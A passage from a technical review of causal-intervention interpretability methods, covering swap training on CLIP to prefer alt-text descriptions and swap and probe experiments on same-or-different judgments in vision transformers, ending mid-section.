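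Interchange training has a similar gap, because it never intervenes on parts of the network outside the alignment. In the pointer network, the four quadrants cover the whole layer, so no part of that layer is left out. Most alignments are less complete. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained this way could match the concept model on the aligned parts while other parts still affected the output. They added a second loss, which trains the network to keep giving the correct answer for the base input when an unaligned part is swapped. They used this method to build 86 small transformers with known internal structure, so that other researchers can test whether their search methods find it. The extra loss covers only inputs from the task, and the unaligned parts may behave differently on other inputs.

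### Later uses

Researchers have applied the method to much more than handwritten digits. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (2022) applied a typed version to the spelling of words. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, supports the training directly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used the method for patients with type 1 diabetes and notes that different alignments can give different results. Researchers have also trained CLIP this way.

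*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss to explain a trained classifier in words. The classifier takes an image and a text, such as a meme that may be offensive, and its weights stay frozen. A small language model, GPT-2, receives the classifier's internal summary of the input and writes an explanation. Another network turns GPT-2's output back into a vector and passes it to a copy of the classifier's final layers. Training swaps the same random 20% of neurons in the original layers and in the copy, and the loss penalises any difference between the two answers. Other losses train the explainer to imitate human-approved explanations, match the classifier's ordinary answers and keep the copied weights close to the originals. The swaps compare one neural network with another, so the method has no concept model with variables such as "digit" or "colour".

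To test the explainer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues change the classifier's internal summary until its answer changes, and check whether the explainer's answer changes with it. Their combined score also includes how often the explainer produces a usable answer. Across four classifiers and three datasets, the full method outscored versions without the swap loss in 10 of 12 cases. Those versions also lacked the loss on the copied weights, so the swaps may not account for all of the improvement.

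In one example, a classifier answers "yes" when asked whether a storm is going on, and the explanation is "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this explanation may expose a shortcut, with the classifier relying on the photograph's lack of colour rather than on the clouds. However, their score checks only the "yes". One could test the reason by showing the classifier the same photograph in colour and seeing whether it still answers "yes".

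## CLIP taught to tell descriptions from captions

*Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of training on CLIP as Geiger and colleagues used for the pointer task. Its variable is the purpose of a text, which isn't visible in the image, unlike the digits in the pointer task. The training also learns which directions encode this variable, whereas Geiger and colleagues chose a site for each digit before training.

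CLIP scores how well a text fits an image by comparing their vectors. This score, called CLIPScore, is also used to grade image descriptions automatically, because it needs no human-written text for comparison. A reliable grade would help blind and low-vision people, whose screen readers read aloud the description stored with an image (alt text). But a text can fit an image well and still be a poor replacement for it.

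*Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the Wikipedia article on bananas. The description in one photograph's alt text is "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas", while the caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main variety on the world market. Readers who can see the photograph learn something from the caption and almost nothing from the description, but the caption gives readers who can't see it hardly any idea of what it looks like.

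To study the difference, Kreiss and colleagues collected images from English Wikipedia that had both kinds of text. From a sample of 10,000 articles, they estimated that about 91% of images have a caption but only 6% have alt text, some of which just reads "alt text" or "Image". After removing these fillers, they had 96,918 images from 41,143 articles, each with a description, a caption and the paragraph that follows the image. Common phrases in the descriptions include "white shirt" and "dark hair". Proper nouns make up over 26% of the text in captions and over 15% in descriptions. In an experiment with 277 participants, descriptions were more useful for imagining the picture, while captions added more information that wasn't in the picture.

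The original CLIP model scores the description higher than the caption for 49.4% of the images, which is about chance.

### Swapping the purpose of a text

The concept model has three variables: the input (an image and a text), the purpose ("describe" or "caption") and the score. The purpose comes from the Concadia label, which records only whether the text was alt text or a caption. The score's mechanism can be any function that ranks an image's description above its caption. Zur and colleagues therefore define a class of concept models, none of which predicts an exact score after a swap.

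Instead, the swap should move the score in a certain direction. Suppose CLIP processes the photograph with its caption, and the swap sets a subspace Z to the value it takes when CLIP processes the same photograph with its description. The score should then be higher than the caption's normal score. Copying Z from the caption into the description's run should make the description's score lower. If s is CLIP's score, the two losses are:

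```
loss_1 = log(1 + exp( s(caption) - s(caption, Z from description) ))
loss_2 = log(1 + exp( s(description, Z from caption) - s(description) ))
```

For example, suppose a caption scores 25. If the swap doesn't change the score, loss_1 is 0.69. If the swap raises the score to 27, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it lowers the score to 23, the loss rises to 2.13. As with the usual DAS loss, training with this loss may exaggerate the effect of purpose.

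Zur and colleagues train CLIP's weights together with the rotation that defines Z, so the network can change to fit the alignment, whereas DAS trains only the rotation.

They don't say which encoder they make the swap in, but it must be the text encoder, because their later tests trace the influence of individual words through Z, and words don't affect the image encoder. The width they give for their model, CLIP ViT-B/32, also matches the text encoder. They give 512, and according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, the text encoder has a width of 512 and the image encoder has a width of 768.

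Zur and colleagues tried layers 6, 8 and 10 of the 12 layers, and subspaces of 32, 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. Layer 10 with 256 dimensions gave the highest accuracy on validation data. These were the latest layer and the largest subspace they tried, so a later layer or a larger subspace might have done better. But purpose has only two values and could fit in a single direction, so a subspace that takes up half the layer could also hold a lot of other information.

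The extra room in half a layer is a problem because a description and a caption of the same image also differ in content. Copying half a layer from the banana description may also bring over "bunches" and "grocery store", which could raise the caption's score simply because they match the photograph. Taking the description from a different image would be a stricter test, since its content would usually fit the base image badly. Zur and colleagues may have done this. They sampled 100,000 training examples from 77,534 × 77,534 possible caption–description pairs, which include texts from different images, although their formula uses the same image throughout.

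Even if every swap moves the score in the right direction, CLIP may still score captions above descriptions. Suppose the score is the sum of a part for content and a part for purpose, and that purpose adds 1 for a description and 0 for a caption. If the caption's content is worth 3 and the description's is worth 0, the caption scores 3 and the description 1. Swapping the purpose raises the caption to 4 and lowers the description to 0, as required, even though the caption had the higher score before the swap. The swap losses never compare the normal scores of the two texts, so they can only produce a preference for descriptions indirectly.

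### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

The obvious alternative is ordinary contrastive fine-tuning, which makes that comparison directly. Zur and colleagues ran CLIP on both texts and trained it to score the description higher, without any swaps. They tried each method both by changing all of CLIP's weights and by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them.

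They also checked how much of its general ability CLIP kept, using three image classification tasks on which it receives no further training: Food101 (types of food), ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five training runs. The classification scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Training | Prefers the description | Food101 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
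| None (original CLIP) | 49.4% | 76.4% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| Contrastive, all weights | 90.1% | 27.8% | 14.6% | 30.9% |
| Contrastive, LoRA | 90.3% | 64.4% | 42.2% | 55.6% |
| Swaps, all weights | 88.9% | 35.1% | 19.5% | 42.8% |
| Swaps, LoRA | 86.6% | 73.6% | 45.1% | 53.7% |

Both methods taught CLIP to prefer descriptions, and contrastive training did so slightly better. Using LoRA affected CLIP's general ability much more than the choice of loss did. With either method, changing all the weights cut CLIP's Food101 score by more than half.

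With LoRA, swap training kept an average of 89% of the original classification scores, compared with 84% for contrastive training. Most of this advantage comes from Food101. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three tasks, and contrastive training has the higher average on CIFAR-100. Zur and colleagues chose which stage of each run to report partly based on its results on these same tasks, so all the trained models may look a little better than they are. In a separate comparison of the best trade-offs, swap training kept about 82% and contrastive training about 80%.

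"Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions" describes swap training as more stable than contrastive training. With LoRA, the interval on Food101 was ±3.2 points for swap training and ±8.3 for contrastive training, but on CIFAR-100 it was slightly wider for swap training. Combining the two losses gave no clear improvement over using one of them. If the only goal is a CLIP model that prefers descriptions, there's little reason to choose swap training, which is more complicated. Its main advantage is that it should put the distinction between descriptions and captions in a known place in the model.

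### Agreement with blind and low-vision readers

A preference for alt text over captions is useful only if it matches what readers want. Zur and colleagues compared CLIP's scores with ratings from an earlier study, *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 16 blind and low-vision people rated 68 descriptions of 18 images on five-point scales. Four people rated each description, which appeared with the Wikipedia article it was written for.

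The original CLIP score had a correlation of only 0.08 with the overall ratings. In Zur and colleagues' main results, this rose to 0.36 after contrastive training with LoRA and to 0.19 after swap training with LoRA. The correlation with ratings of how well readers could imagine the picture rose from 0.10 to 0.38 with contrastive training and 0.27 with swap training. Fine-tuning on Concadia seems to help, but contrastive training, the simpler method, did better in these results.

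The paper's more detailed breakdown of the same ratings gives different figures. Contrastive training with LoRA and swap training of all the weights both reach 0.29 for overall quality. For imagining the picture, swap training of all the weights scores highest, at 0.34. The ranking of the methods is therefore uncertain. The error margins in both sets of results account for differences between training runs, but not for the small number of texts. With 68 texts, the standard error of a correlation is roughly 0.12.

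The ratings also test the purpose variable indirectly. The writers of all 68 texts were trying to replace the image, so every text is a description. The correlations therefore show whether CLIP can tell good descriptions from bad ones, whereas it was trained to tell descriptions from captions.

Any score of this kind is also limited because CLIP takes only the image and the description as input, not the article they appear in. A description of a park that focuses on its gazebo is useful in an article about gazebos but not when the same photograph illustrates an article about sculpture, and CLIP gives it the same score in both. Kreiss and colleagues found that relevance to the article predicted the overall ratings about as strongly as how easily readers could imagine the picture. *ContextRef* (2023), a benchmark for such scores, also presents images and descriptions in context and would be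 a useful further test.

### What the subspace carries

Zur and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributes to the trained CLIP model's score. They calculated the total contribution, the contribution through the subspace Z only, and the contribution that bypasses Z. For a photograph of Jimi Hendrix playing the guitar, his name raised the total score because it fits the picture, but its contribution through Z was negative. This makes sense if Z represents a text's purpose, because names are more typical of captions than of descriptions.

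In the first version of the paper, the contributions through Z for a picture of mushrooms add up to +5.77 for the description and −2.99 for the caption. For a block of flats, they add up to −1.38 and −9.15. The description has the higher total in both examples, but a negative total, like the one for the second description, doesn't mean that CLIP treats the text as a caption.

Zur and colleagues then tested a broader prediction. Descriptions should help people picture a scene, so words that are easy to picture should contribute more through Z. For 100 descriptions and 100 captions, they compared each word's contribution with human ratings of how concrete the word is and how easily it evokes an image.

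| Training (LoRA) | Rating | Correlation through Z | Correlation around Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Concreteness | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Swaps | Ease of picturing | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Contrastive | Concreteness | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Contrastive | Ease of picturing | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Swap training concentrated the relationship in Z, while contrastive training left it on both sides. This is the paper's best evidence that the method puts something related to the distinction in one place. The correlations are weak, though, since 0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variation between words. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility proof also covers integrated gradients.

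A more direct test would make swaps with new texts and count how often the score moves in the predicted direction. Zur and colleagues don't report this number or any other form of IIA. The 86.6% preference for descriptions measures CLIP's ordinary behaviour, and contrastive training shows that a model with no separate purpose variable could achieve it too.

Swapping Z between two texts with the same purpose would be a good control, because the score should barely change if Z carries only purpose. Texts that break the usual pattern would also help, such as a description of a news photograph that has to name the politicians in it, or a caption with no names. If Z takes its caption value for every text that contains a name, it carries a cue that usually goes with purpose rather than purpose itself. A model could use either one to predict Concadia's labels, much as a model in Bunnapradist's experiment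 could use any of several cues to predict the invented classes.

Even if Z passed these tests, we would learn little about how CLIP normally works. The original model did not tend to score descriptions above captions, and Zur and colleagues trained the subspace into it. They call their results a proof of concept with one model and one dataset. The experiment also tests how CLIP processes text more than how it processes images, since the swap doesn't change the image encoder's activity.

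### Subspaces for visible concepts

More recent work on CLIP has looked for subspaces that represent visible properties, but mostly without swaps. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (2025) builds these subspaces from text. It takes prompts that differ in one concept, computes the pairwise differences between their text vectors, and finds the main directions of these differences. With prompts such as "a red circle" and "a blue circle", the directions should represent colour. Because CLIP puts images and texts in the same space, the method can then use these directions to change image vectors.

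*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) learns a matrix with one direction for each concept in a fixed vocabulary. For each concept, it measures how strongly the concept is present in the image's vector and in the class label's vector, then multiplies the two numbers. For example, the product for "stripes" indicates how much stripes contribute to the match between a photograph and the label "zebra".

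Both methods use the vectors that CLIP's encoders output. An experimenter could turn the first method into a distributed swap by replacing the colour part of one image's vector with the colour part of another's. If the base is a red circle and the source is a blue square, the new vector should match "a blue circle" best. This would test a visible concept, with an expected answer that fits neither image. But CLIP only compares vectors after this point, so a success would show that its output separates colour from shape, not that the image encoder used separate variables to compute that output. Testing that requires an earlier swap, among the patch tokens.

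## Shape and colour in transformers that judge "same or different"

Lepori and colleagues made swaps at this earlier stage, among the patch tokens, in vision transformers that judge whether two drawn objects match in both shape and colour. Their concept model, the seven-variable graph from the beginning, compares the shapes and the colours separately and answers "same" only if both match. Their first experiments test whether the network stores each object's shape and colour in a way that lets an experimenter replace one without changing the other properties.

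### The images and the networks

The 16 shapes and 16 colours make 256 possible objects. Lepori and colleagues drew them in pairs on a white background and made 6,400 images each for training, validation and testing, half of them "same". Most of the networks cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For these networks, each object is about 28 pixels wide and lies within a block of four patches, where its position can vary slightly.

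The colours are noisy. For example, the red, green and blue values of a "red" pixel vary randomly around 233, 30 and 90, with a standard deviation of 10. Two red circles therefore have different pixel values, so the network can't solve the task by checking whether pixels match exactly.

Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained ViT-Base networks and trained a sixth from random weights. Pretraining used 400 million captioned images for CLIP, 142 million unlabelled images for DINOv2, 14.2 million labelled ImageNet images for a classifier, and 1.28 million images each for MAE and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The pretrained networks were correct on 95.6% to 99.5% of new images, and the sixth was correct on 80.5%.

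A network could do nearly as well by comparing only colours. If the "different" pairs are a random sample of all possible pairs, only about 6% of them match in colour, so this shortcut would give the right answer for about 97% of the images. Networks may well learn such a shortcut. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned CLIP's vision transformer on objects that either matched completely or differed in shape, texture and colour. When tested on objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes, it answered "same" 89% of the time. When fine-tuned on plain grey shapes instead, it did so only 2% of the time.

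### One colour swap

Suppose the base image shows a red circle and a blue circle, and the source image shows a blue square and a green triangle. The right answer for both is "different". The swap copies the colour of the blue square into the red circle. The base now has two blue circles, so the concept model predicts "same".

| What the swap actually copies | Objects in the base afterwards | Answer |
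|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | red circle, blue circle | "different" |
| The source's final answer | red circle, blue circle | "different" |
| The square's shape | red square, blue circle | "different" |
| The whole square | blue square, blue circle | "different" |
| The square's colour | blue circle, blue circle | "same" |

Only the last row gives the predicted answer. The fourth row depends on the source object having a different shape from the base object. If the source object were a blue circle, copying the whole object would also give "same", and the swap wouldn't show that colour is separate from shape. In their written description of the pairs, Lepori and colleagues specify the source object's colour but not its shape.

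Other pairs test the opposite change, from "same" to "different". The base might show two red circles and the source two blue squares, both "same". Copying blue into one of the circles should change the answer to "different". This is much easier to achieve, because anything that makes the two objects unlike is enough, including copying the whole square or damaging one object's tokens.

Every swap should change the answer, so a swap that has no effect scores 0%, as does one that copies the source's answer. If the set has equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, a swap that always produces "different" scores 50%. A score well above 50% therefore requires many changes from "different" to "same", which are harder to produce by accident.

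### Learning which directions carry colour

Lepori and colleagues used DAS to search each layer separately for a colour subspace and a shape subspace. They generated 2,000 pairs from the network's training images and tested the result on pairs from its test images.

Like Boundless DAS, their version learns a mask together with the rotation, but the mask can select any set of rotated coordinates instead of a single interval. A small penalty on the number of selected coordinates discourages copying more than necessary.

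A rotation of 768 coordinates has 294,528 free parameters, far more than 2,000 pairs can determine, so it matters that the test pairs are new. The new pairs still contain the same 16 shapes and 16 colours, so the scores don't show whether the directions would work for a new colour.

An object's four patches share one rotation and one mask, and the search shuffles the source object's patches during training but not during the test. These constraints are probably much harder to satisfy for shape than for colour. A patch in the middle of a red object is red from the start, but a star's top right corner doesn't look like its bottom left, so a shape swap can work only after the patches have exchanged information.

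### Where the swaps succeed

In the CLIP and DINOv2 networks, swaps of colour and swaps of shape both succeeded in the early layers. From layer 5 onwards (counting from 0), swaps at the object's patches performed at or below chance. The DINO, MAE and ImageNet networks and the one trained from scratch showed weaker separation between colour and shape. Lepori and colleagues plot the scores by layer without listing the values, and give no error bars because they preferred to show each network separately rather than average over several.

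The below-chance scores in the later layers mean that many swaps left the answer unchanged. If the swaps had only damaged the object, they would still have succeeded on the pairs that should change to "different", and the score would have been about 50%. The colour may still be readable from the object's patches in these layers, but the network has mostly stopped using it there.

These results support only part of the concept model. A network that adds up differences into one overall mismatch score would also pass these swaps. Ruling this out requires intervening on "same" itself, which Lepori and colleagues tried in a version of the task with four objects.

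### Attention within objects and between them

Only attention can combine information about the two objects, so Lepori and colleagues also examined what each of the 144 attention heads in a ViT-Base attends to. For each object, they measured how much attention its patches gave to patches outside the object, excluding the CLS token. They took the higher of the two values in each image and averaged it over 500 "same" and 500 "different" images. Heads with a score near 0 attend mostly within an object, and those with a score near 1 attend mostly outside it.

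In the CLIP network, heads that attend within an object dominate layers 0 to 5. Attention within objects peaks at layer 3, and attention from one object to the other peaks at layer 6. Attention from the objects to the background starts to rise around layer 4 and, after layer 6, makes up nearly all the attention from object tokens to other patches. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network has by then moved its processing into background patches used as storage, like those described earlier. In a CLIP network with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, each large enough for a whole object, the within-object and between-object peaks also fell at layers 3 and 6.

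Four heads illustrate the sequence in the network with smaller patches:

| Head | Attention pattern | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 5 | From left to right within each object | Compare neighbouring parts of an object |
| Layer 5, head 9 | Among all four patches of each object | Combine the parts into a whole |
| Layer 6, head 11 | From one object to the other | Compare the objects |
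| Layer 10, head 6 | To object and background patches | Store information, perhaps the answer |

The roles in the last column are interpretations of the attention patterns. A pattern shows which tokens a head reads from, but not whether it reads colour, shape or something else. The swaps provide that information for the early layers, where changing the colour at an object's patches changes the answer.

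The two experiments roughly agree on the timing, but the swaps stop working at layer 5, one layer before attention between the objects peaks. If the network made the whole comparison in layer 6, changing an object's colour at layer 5 should still have an effect. Attention between the objects rises steadily through the earlier layers, so the network has probably done much of the comparison before the peak. It may also have copied the colours to other tokens, where a swap at the object's patches can't change them.

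Li and colleagues probed for whether two patches show the same object, and also intervened on this information. In DINOv2-Large, they isolated the part of each patch token that carries it and shuffled that part across the image. This made the network's activity less useful for outlining individual objects. The score for overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, even though they retrained the component that draws the outlines.

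But the grouping appears later in Li and colleagues' study. They could read it best about two-thirds of the way through CLIP and three-quarters of the way through DINOv2-Large, whereas attention within objects peaks at layer 3 of 12 in Lepori and colleagues' networks. Attention may need several layers to build up the grouping. Li and colleagues' networks were also larger and were not fine-tuned on this task. Their images were photographs, where the fading with distance that Singal measured matters more than it does for drawn objects only two patches wide.

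### Why the networks differ

| Pretraining | Colour and shape subspaces | Two attention stages | Accuracy on new drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | clearly separate | yes | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 | clearly separate | yes, less cleanly | 99.5% |
| ImageNet labels | less separate | roughly | 97.5% |
| DINO | less separate | no | 95.6% |
| MAE | less separate | no | 98.0% |
| None | less separate | no | 80.5% |

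The MAE network gets 98% of the drawings right without a clear division between the two stages, so the CLIP network's procedure is apparently not the only way to do the task well.

Lepori and colleagues think the amount of pretraining data may matter more than the type of training. The two networks with the clearest separation saw by far the most images, but they also differ from the others in their training methods, so six networks aren't enough to tell which factor matters more. Li and colleagues instead attribute the grouping of patches to the training method. In their tests, a probe read this grouping slightly more accurately from a larger network trained on ImageNet labels than from CLIP (84.2% against 82.9%), even though CLIP's dataset was much larger. This is some evidence that data alone isn't the explanation, although grouping patches isn't the same as separating colour from shape.

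### Copying from the wrong object

A successful colour swap could mean that the source object's tokens carry that object's colour, or that they carry information about the whole source image, since attention can spread it to every patch. To distinguish between these explanations, Lepori and colleagues copied from the other object in the source image.

In the example, this means copying the colour of the green triangle instead of the blue square. The red circle becomes green, the other circle stays blue, and the answer should remain "different". If the network changed its answer to "same", either the triangle's tokens would have to contain information about the blue square, or the swap would have to favour "same" regardless of colour.

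For pairs that should change from "same" to "different", the control doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If the source has two blue squares, copying from either one gives the same colour and breaks the match in the base. Lepori and colleagues point out that the control can succeed on these pairs but should fail on the others. Its score stayed at or below chance, as expected if the colours belong to particular objects.

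The control reuses directions learned from the correct object. A stricter control would repeat the search with the wrong object as the source and train it to produce the same answers. If that search also succeeded on new pairs, DAS could force the answers without copying the relevant colour.

### A leak in the four-object task

The four-object task has a pair of objects in the top left corner and a second pair elsewhere. The network must classify whether the two pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The swap changes the colour or shape of one object, which reverses its pair's relation and therefore the final answer.

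To make a source image, Lepori and colleagues took the base image and gave an object in the other pair the colour or shape that they wanted to copy. This edit sometimes reverses the answer too. For example:

```
                first pair                    second pair                   answer
base            red circle, red circle        blue square, green square     "different"
source          blue circle, red circle       blue square, green square     "same"
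predicted       red circle, red circle        blue square, blue square      "same"
after swap
```

The swap is supposed to copy blue from the source's first circle into the green square. But the source's final answer is the same as the answer predicted for the swap, so a swap that copied only the final answer would also pass.

If the first pair in the base doesn't match, the edit normally leaves its relation unchanged. For example, if the pair is a red circle and a green triangle, turning the circle blue still gives two different objects. The source therefore has the same answer as the base, and copying that answer fails.

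The leak occurs whenever the pair that supplies the copied property matches in the base. Both pairs match in a quarter of the images, and exactly one of them matches in half. The source object comes from the matching pair in all of the former and in half of the latter, so the leak affects about 50% of the swaps:

```
0.25 × 1  +  0.50 × 0.5  =  0.50
```

Lepori and colleagues admit this flaw and suggest that it may explain why scores in the four-object task stay near 50% in the deeper layers. Copying the final answer gives the right result in only half of the cases, so it can't by itself raise the score above about 50%. The flaw matters less in the early layers, where the object tokens are unlikely to contain a finished answer yet. In the two-object task, base and source always share an answer, so this leak can't occur.

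### Do separate properties help with new combinations?

A network that stores colour and shape separately should find it easier to handle new combinations of familiar colours and shapes. Lepori and colleagues tested this by training the networks again with only two colours for each shape, or 32 of the 256 possible objects. They measured separation by averaging each network's best swap scores for colour and shape, then compared this average with the network's accuracy on familiar combinations, unseen combinations, and new shapes and colours. Networks with higher averages were more accurate on all three kinds of images, in both the two-object and the four-object task.

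| Pretraining | Two objects, unseen combinations | Four objects, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet labels | 95.7% | 84.0% |
| DINO | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| None | 76.0% | 50.0% |

This is only modest evidence that separation causes better generalisation. In the two-object task, the five pretrained networks are within four percentage points of each other, and the network without pretraining is far below them. That network never learned the four-object task, so the comparison there is mainly of CLIP and DINOv2 with three networks that are similar to each other. CLIP and DINOv2 also had much more pretraining data, which could have improved both their swap scores and their accuracy.

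The two measures aren't fully independent either. Some source images used for the swaps contain combinations the network didn't see in training, and a network that processes such images badly will tend to fail both the swaps and the accuracy test. Lepori and colleagues call the correlation "not extremely surprising" for this reason.

The colour shortcut is also more accurate with only 32 objects. If each colour appears with two shapes, comparing colours alone gives the right answer for about 98.4% of the training images. Four of the pretrained networks scored exactly 98.1% on those images, although they scored 100% when trained on all 256 objects. They may have failed on the same few pairs that match in one property. In that case, the swap score would partly measure whether the network had learned to compare both properties.

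Lepori and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding a training loss that forces networks to represent shape and colour separately. This improved accuracy on unseen combinations in networks trained from scratch.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the link. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study encoders that turn an image into one vector, from which linear classifiers read each concept. They prove that, for concepts with two values each, strict generalisation to all combinations requires the vector to be a sum with one part per concept. The differences between colours must also be at right angles to the differences between shapes. "Strict" here means that the classifiers must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on.

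A swap works perfectly on vectors of this kind:

```
z(red circle)   = u_red  + v_circle
z(blue square)  = u_blue + v_square

replace the colour part of the first with that of the second:
z_new           = u_blue + v_circle  =  z(blue circle)
```

Because the colour differences are at right angles to the shape differences, DAS can look for a rotation that puts them in separate coordinates. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows how to recover the colour and shape parts without searching for a rotation. For instance, averaging the vectors of all red objects gives the part for "red", up to a shift that all the parts share. A swap built from these averages would be a useful check on DAS because it would have far less freedom to fit accidental patterns than a trained rotation.

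Real encoders fit this description only partly. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, Uselis and colleagues found that a sum of separate parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation that the classifiers could use, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. When they trained classifiers on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others, accuracy was higher for encoders closer to the ideal sum on all three datasets.

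This is also a correlation, but it covers many more encoders and doesn't depend on learned swaps. However, it concerns naming a property from the encoder's output, and judging "same" also requires comparing two objects' properties.

### From drawings to rendered scenes

Lepori and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned networks on 1,024 photorealistic images, without further training. They rendered pairs of 3D objects on a table, using 16 objects, four camera angles and random rotations. One object could partly hide the other, and two copies of the same object could look quite different because of their angle and lighting.

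The CLIP network got 93.9% of these images right. DINOv2 got 48.0%, and the other networks got between 49.9% and 53.0%, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. Tartaglini and colleagues found similar results in their earlier study, where CLIP's vision transformers reached median accuracies of 80% to 90% on images of this kind. They trained each network five times, and one run of their best model generalised much worse than the rest to new kinds of drawings, so a single score like 93.9% could vary quite a bit between runs.

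DINOv2 couldn't tell whether objects in the rendered scenes were the same, so good results on the drawings don't guarantee success there. On the drawings, it had clearly separate subspaces for colour and shape and was slightly more accurate than CLIP. On the rendered scenes, its attention still moved from within objects to between them, though a little less cleanly than CLIP's. The attention patterns aren't enough to determine whether its description of each object changed too much with the viewing angle or the comparison itself failed. Swaps could help to distinguish these explanations, but the objects no longer fit the patch grid, so the experimenter would first have to work out which patches to copy.

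The 16 objects vary in shape, texture and colour together, so a network could tell many of them apart by colour or texture alone. CLIP may therefore have succeeded without comparing shapes. Rendering pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes could test whether it also compares shapes in these scenes. CLIP often called such pairs "same" in Tartaglini and colleagues' drawings.

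## The relation "same" as a variable inside the network

Swapping shape and colour tests what a network compares, but not whether it represents the result of the comparison. In the two-object task, that result is also the final answer, so a site that seems to hold "same" may only hold the network's answer. The four-object task avoids this problem.

### Two pairs of objects

Psychologists call this task relational match-to-sample. In the usual version, an animal or a child sees a pair such as two diamonds and then chooses between a pair that matches and a pair that doesn't. Geiger and colleagues note that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and other primates have not shown success. Two-year-olds manage it only with the help of explicit symbols. In the four-object version that Lepori and colleagues use, both pairs are in one image. The concept model has two intermediate variables:

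```
same_A = 1 if objects 1 and 2 match in shape and colour, else 0
same_B = 1 if objects 3 and 4 match in shape and colour, else 0
answer = "same" if same_A = same_B, else "different"
```

| First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| red circle, red circle | blue square, blue square | "same" |
| red circle, red circle | blue square, green star | "different" |
| red circle, yellow cross | blue square, blue square | "different" |
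| red circle, yellow cross | blue square, green star | "same" |

Each pair affects the answer only through its relation, but neither relation determines the answer by itself. If the first pair matches, the answer can still be "same" or "different", so evidence of a match can't simply push the network towards "same" the way it could in the two-object task. The network has to compute something equivalent to each pair's relation and then combine the two.

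The network could also solve the task without keeping the relations in separate places, by counting the matching pairs and answering "same" when the count is zero or two. An experimenter then couldn't change one pair's relation at the site that holds the count.

After fine-tuning on all 256 objects, the CLIP network got 98.3% of new images right and DINOv2 got 98.2%. MAE reached 93.4%, the ImageNet network 89.3%, DINO 87.7%, and the network trained from scratch 50.1%. A network that compared only colours would get about 94% if the non-matching pairs are a random sample, so only CLIP and DINOv2 clearly did better than colour comparison alone.

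### Reading the relation from a pair's tokens

Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a pair's relation from the tokens of its two objects. For CLIP, accuracy peaked at about layer 5 and stayed at that level in later layers.

This is better evidence than a probe for colour would be, because a linear probe can't compare two colours by itself. Suppose the tokens held only the two colours, each in its own place. The probe would give the first object's colour a score f and the second object's colour a score g, and answer "same" if the sum was above a threshold t. It would need

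```
f(red) + g(red)  > t        f(blue) + g(blue) > t
f(red) + g(blue) < t        f(blue) + g(red)  < t
```

Adding up the first row shows that the four scores total more than 2t, but adding up the second row shows that they total less than 2t, which is impossible. If the probe succeeds, some earlier step must have combined information about the two objects. Li and colleagues found the same limit when they probed whether two patches belong to one object. A probe that multiplied the features of the two patches did much better than a linear one.

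The probe could still be detecting "same colour", which would give the right answer for about 97% of pairs. Testing it on pairs that differ only in shape would show whether it is.

### Adding the opposite relation

The probe has one row of weights for "same" and one for "different", and each row is a direction in the residual stream. Lepori and colleagues added the "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair, or the "same" direction to the tokens of a pair that didn't match, and checked whether the final answer changed.

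Changing the relation in the objects' tokens had a reliable effect at layer 5. In deeper layers the effect dropped sharply, although the probe could still read the relation there. In this task, attention between the two objects of a pair also peaks at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaks later. The later layers have probably already read the relation by then, so changing it in the objects' tokens is too late.

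As a control, they added the direction for the relation the pair already had, such as the "same" direction for a matching pair. This had little effect in any layer, so the successful changes weren't just damage from adding a large vector.

The task also helps rule out a vector that simply pushes the network towards one final answer. Adding the "different" vector to a matching pair should change the answer to "different" if the other pair matches, but to "same" if it doesn't, so such a vector would fail in half of these cases.

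The intervention also worked very well in DINOv2, but much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE networks. For DINO and ImageNet, halving or doubling the added vector didn't help much. These networks still got 88% to 93% of the images right, so they may represent the relation in a way that depends on the objects, or rely on colour.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that CLIP has one direction for "same" and another for "different" at layer 5. However, a two-way probe's decision depends only on the difference between its two rows of weights, so their result fits equally well with a single axis that has "same" at one end and "different" at the other.

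### Why adding a direction is weaker than a swap

Let u be a vector of length 1 along this axis. A swap replaces the base's position on the axis with the source's, whereas the experiment above adds a fixed vector d:

```
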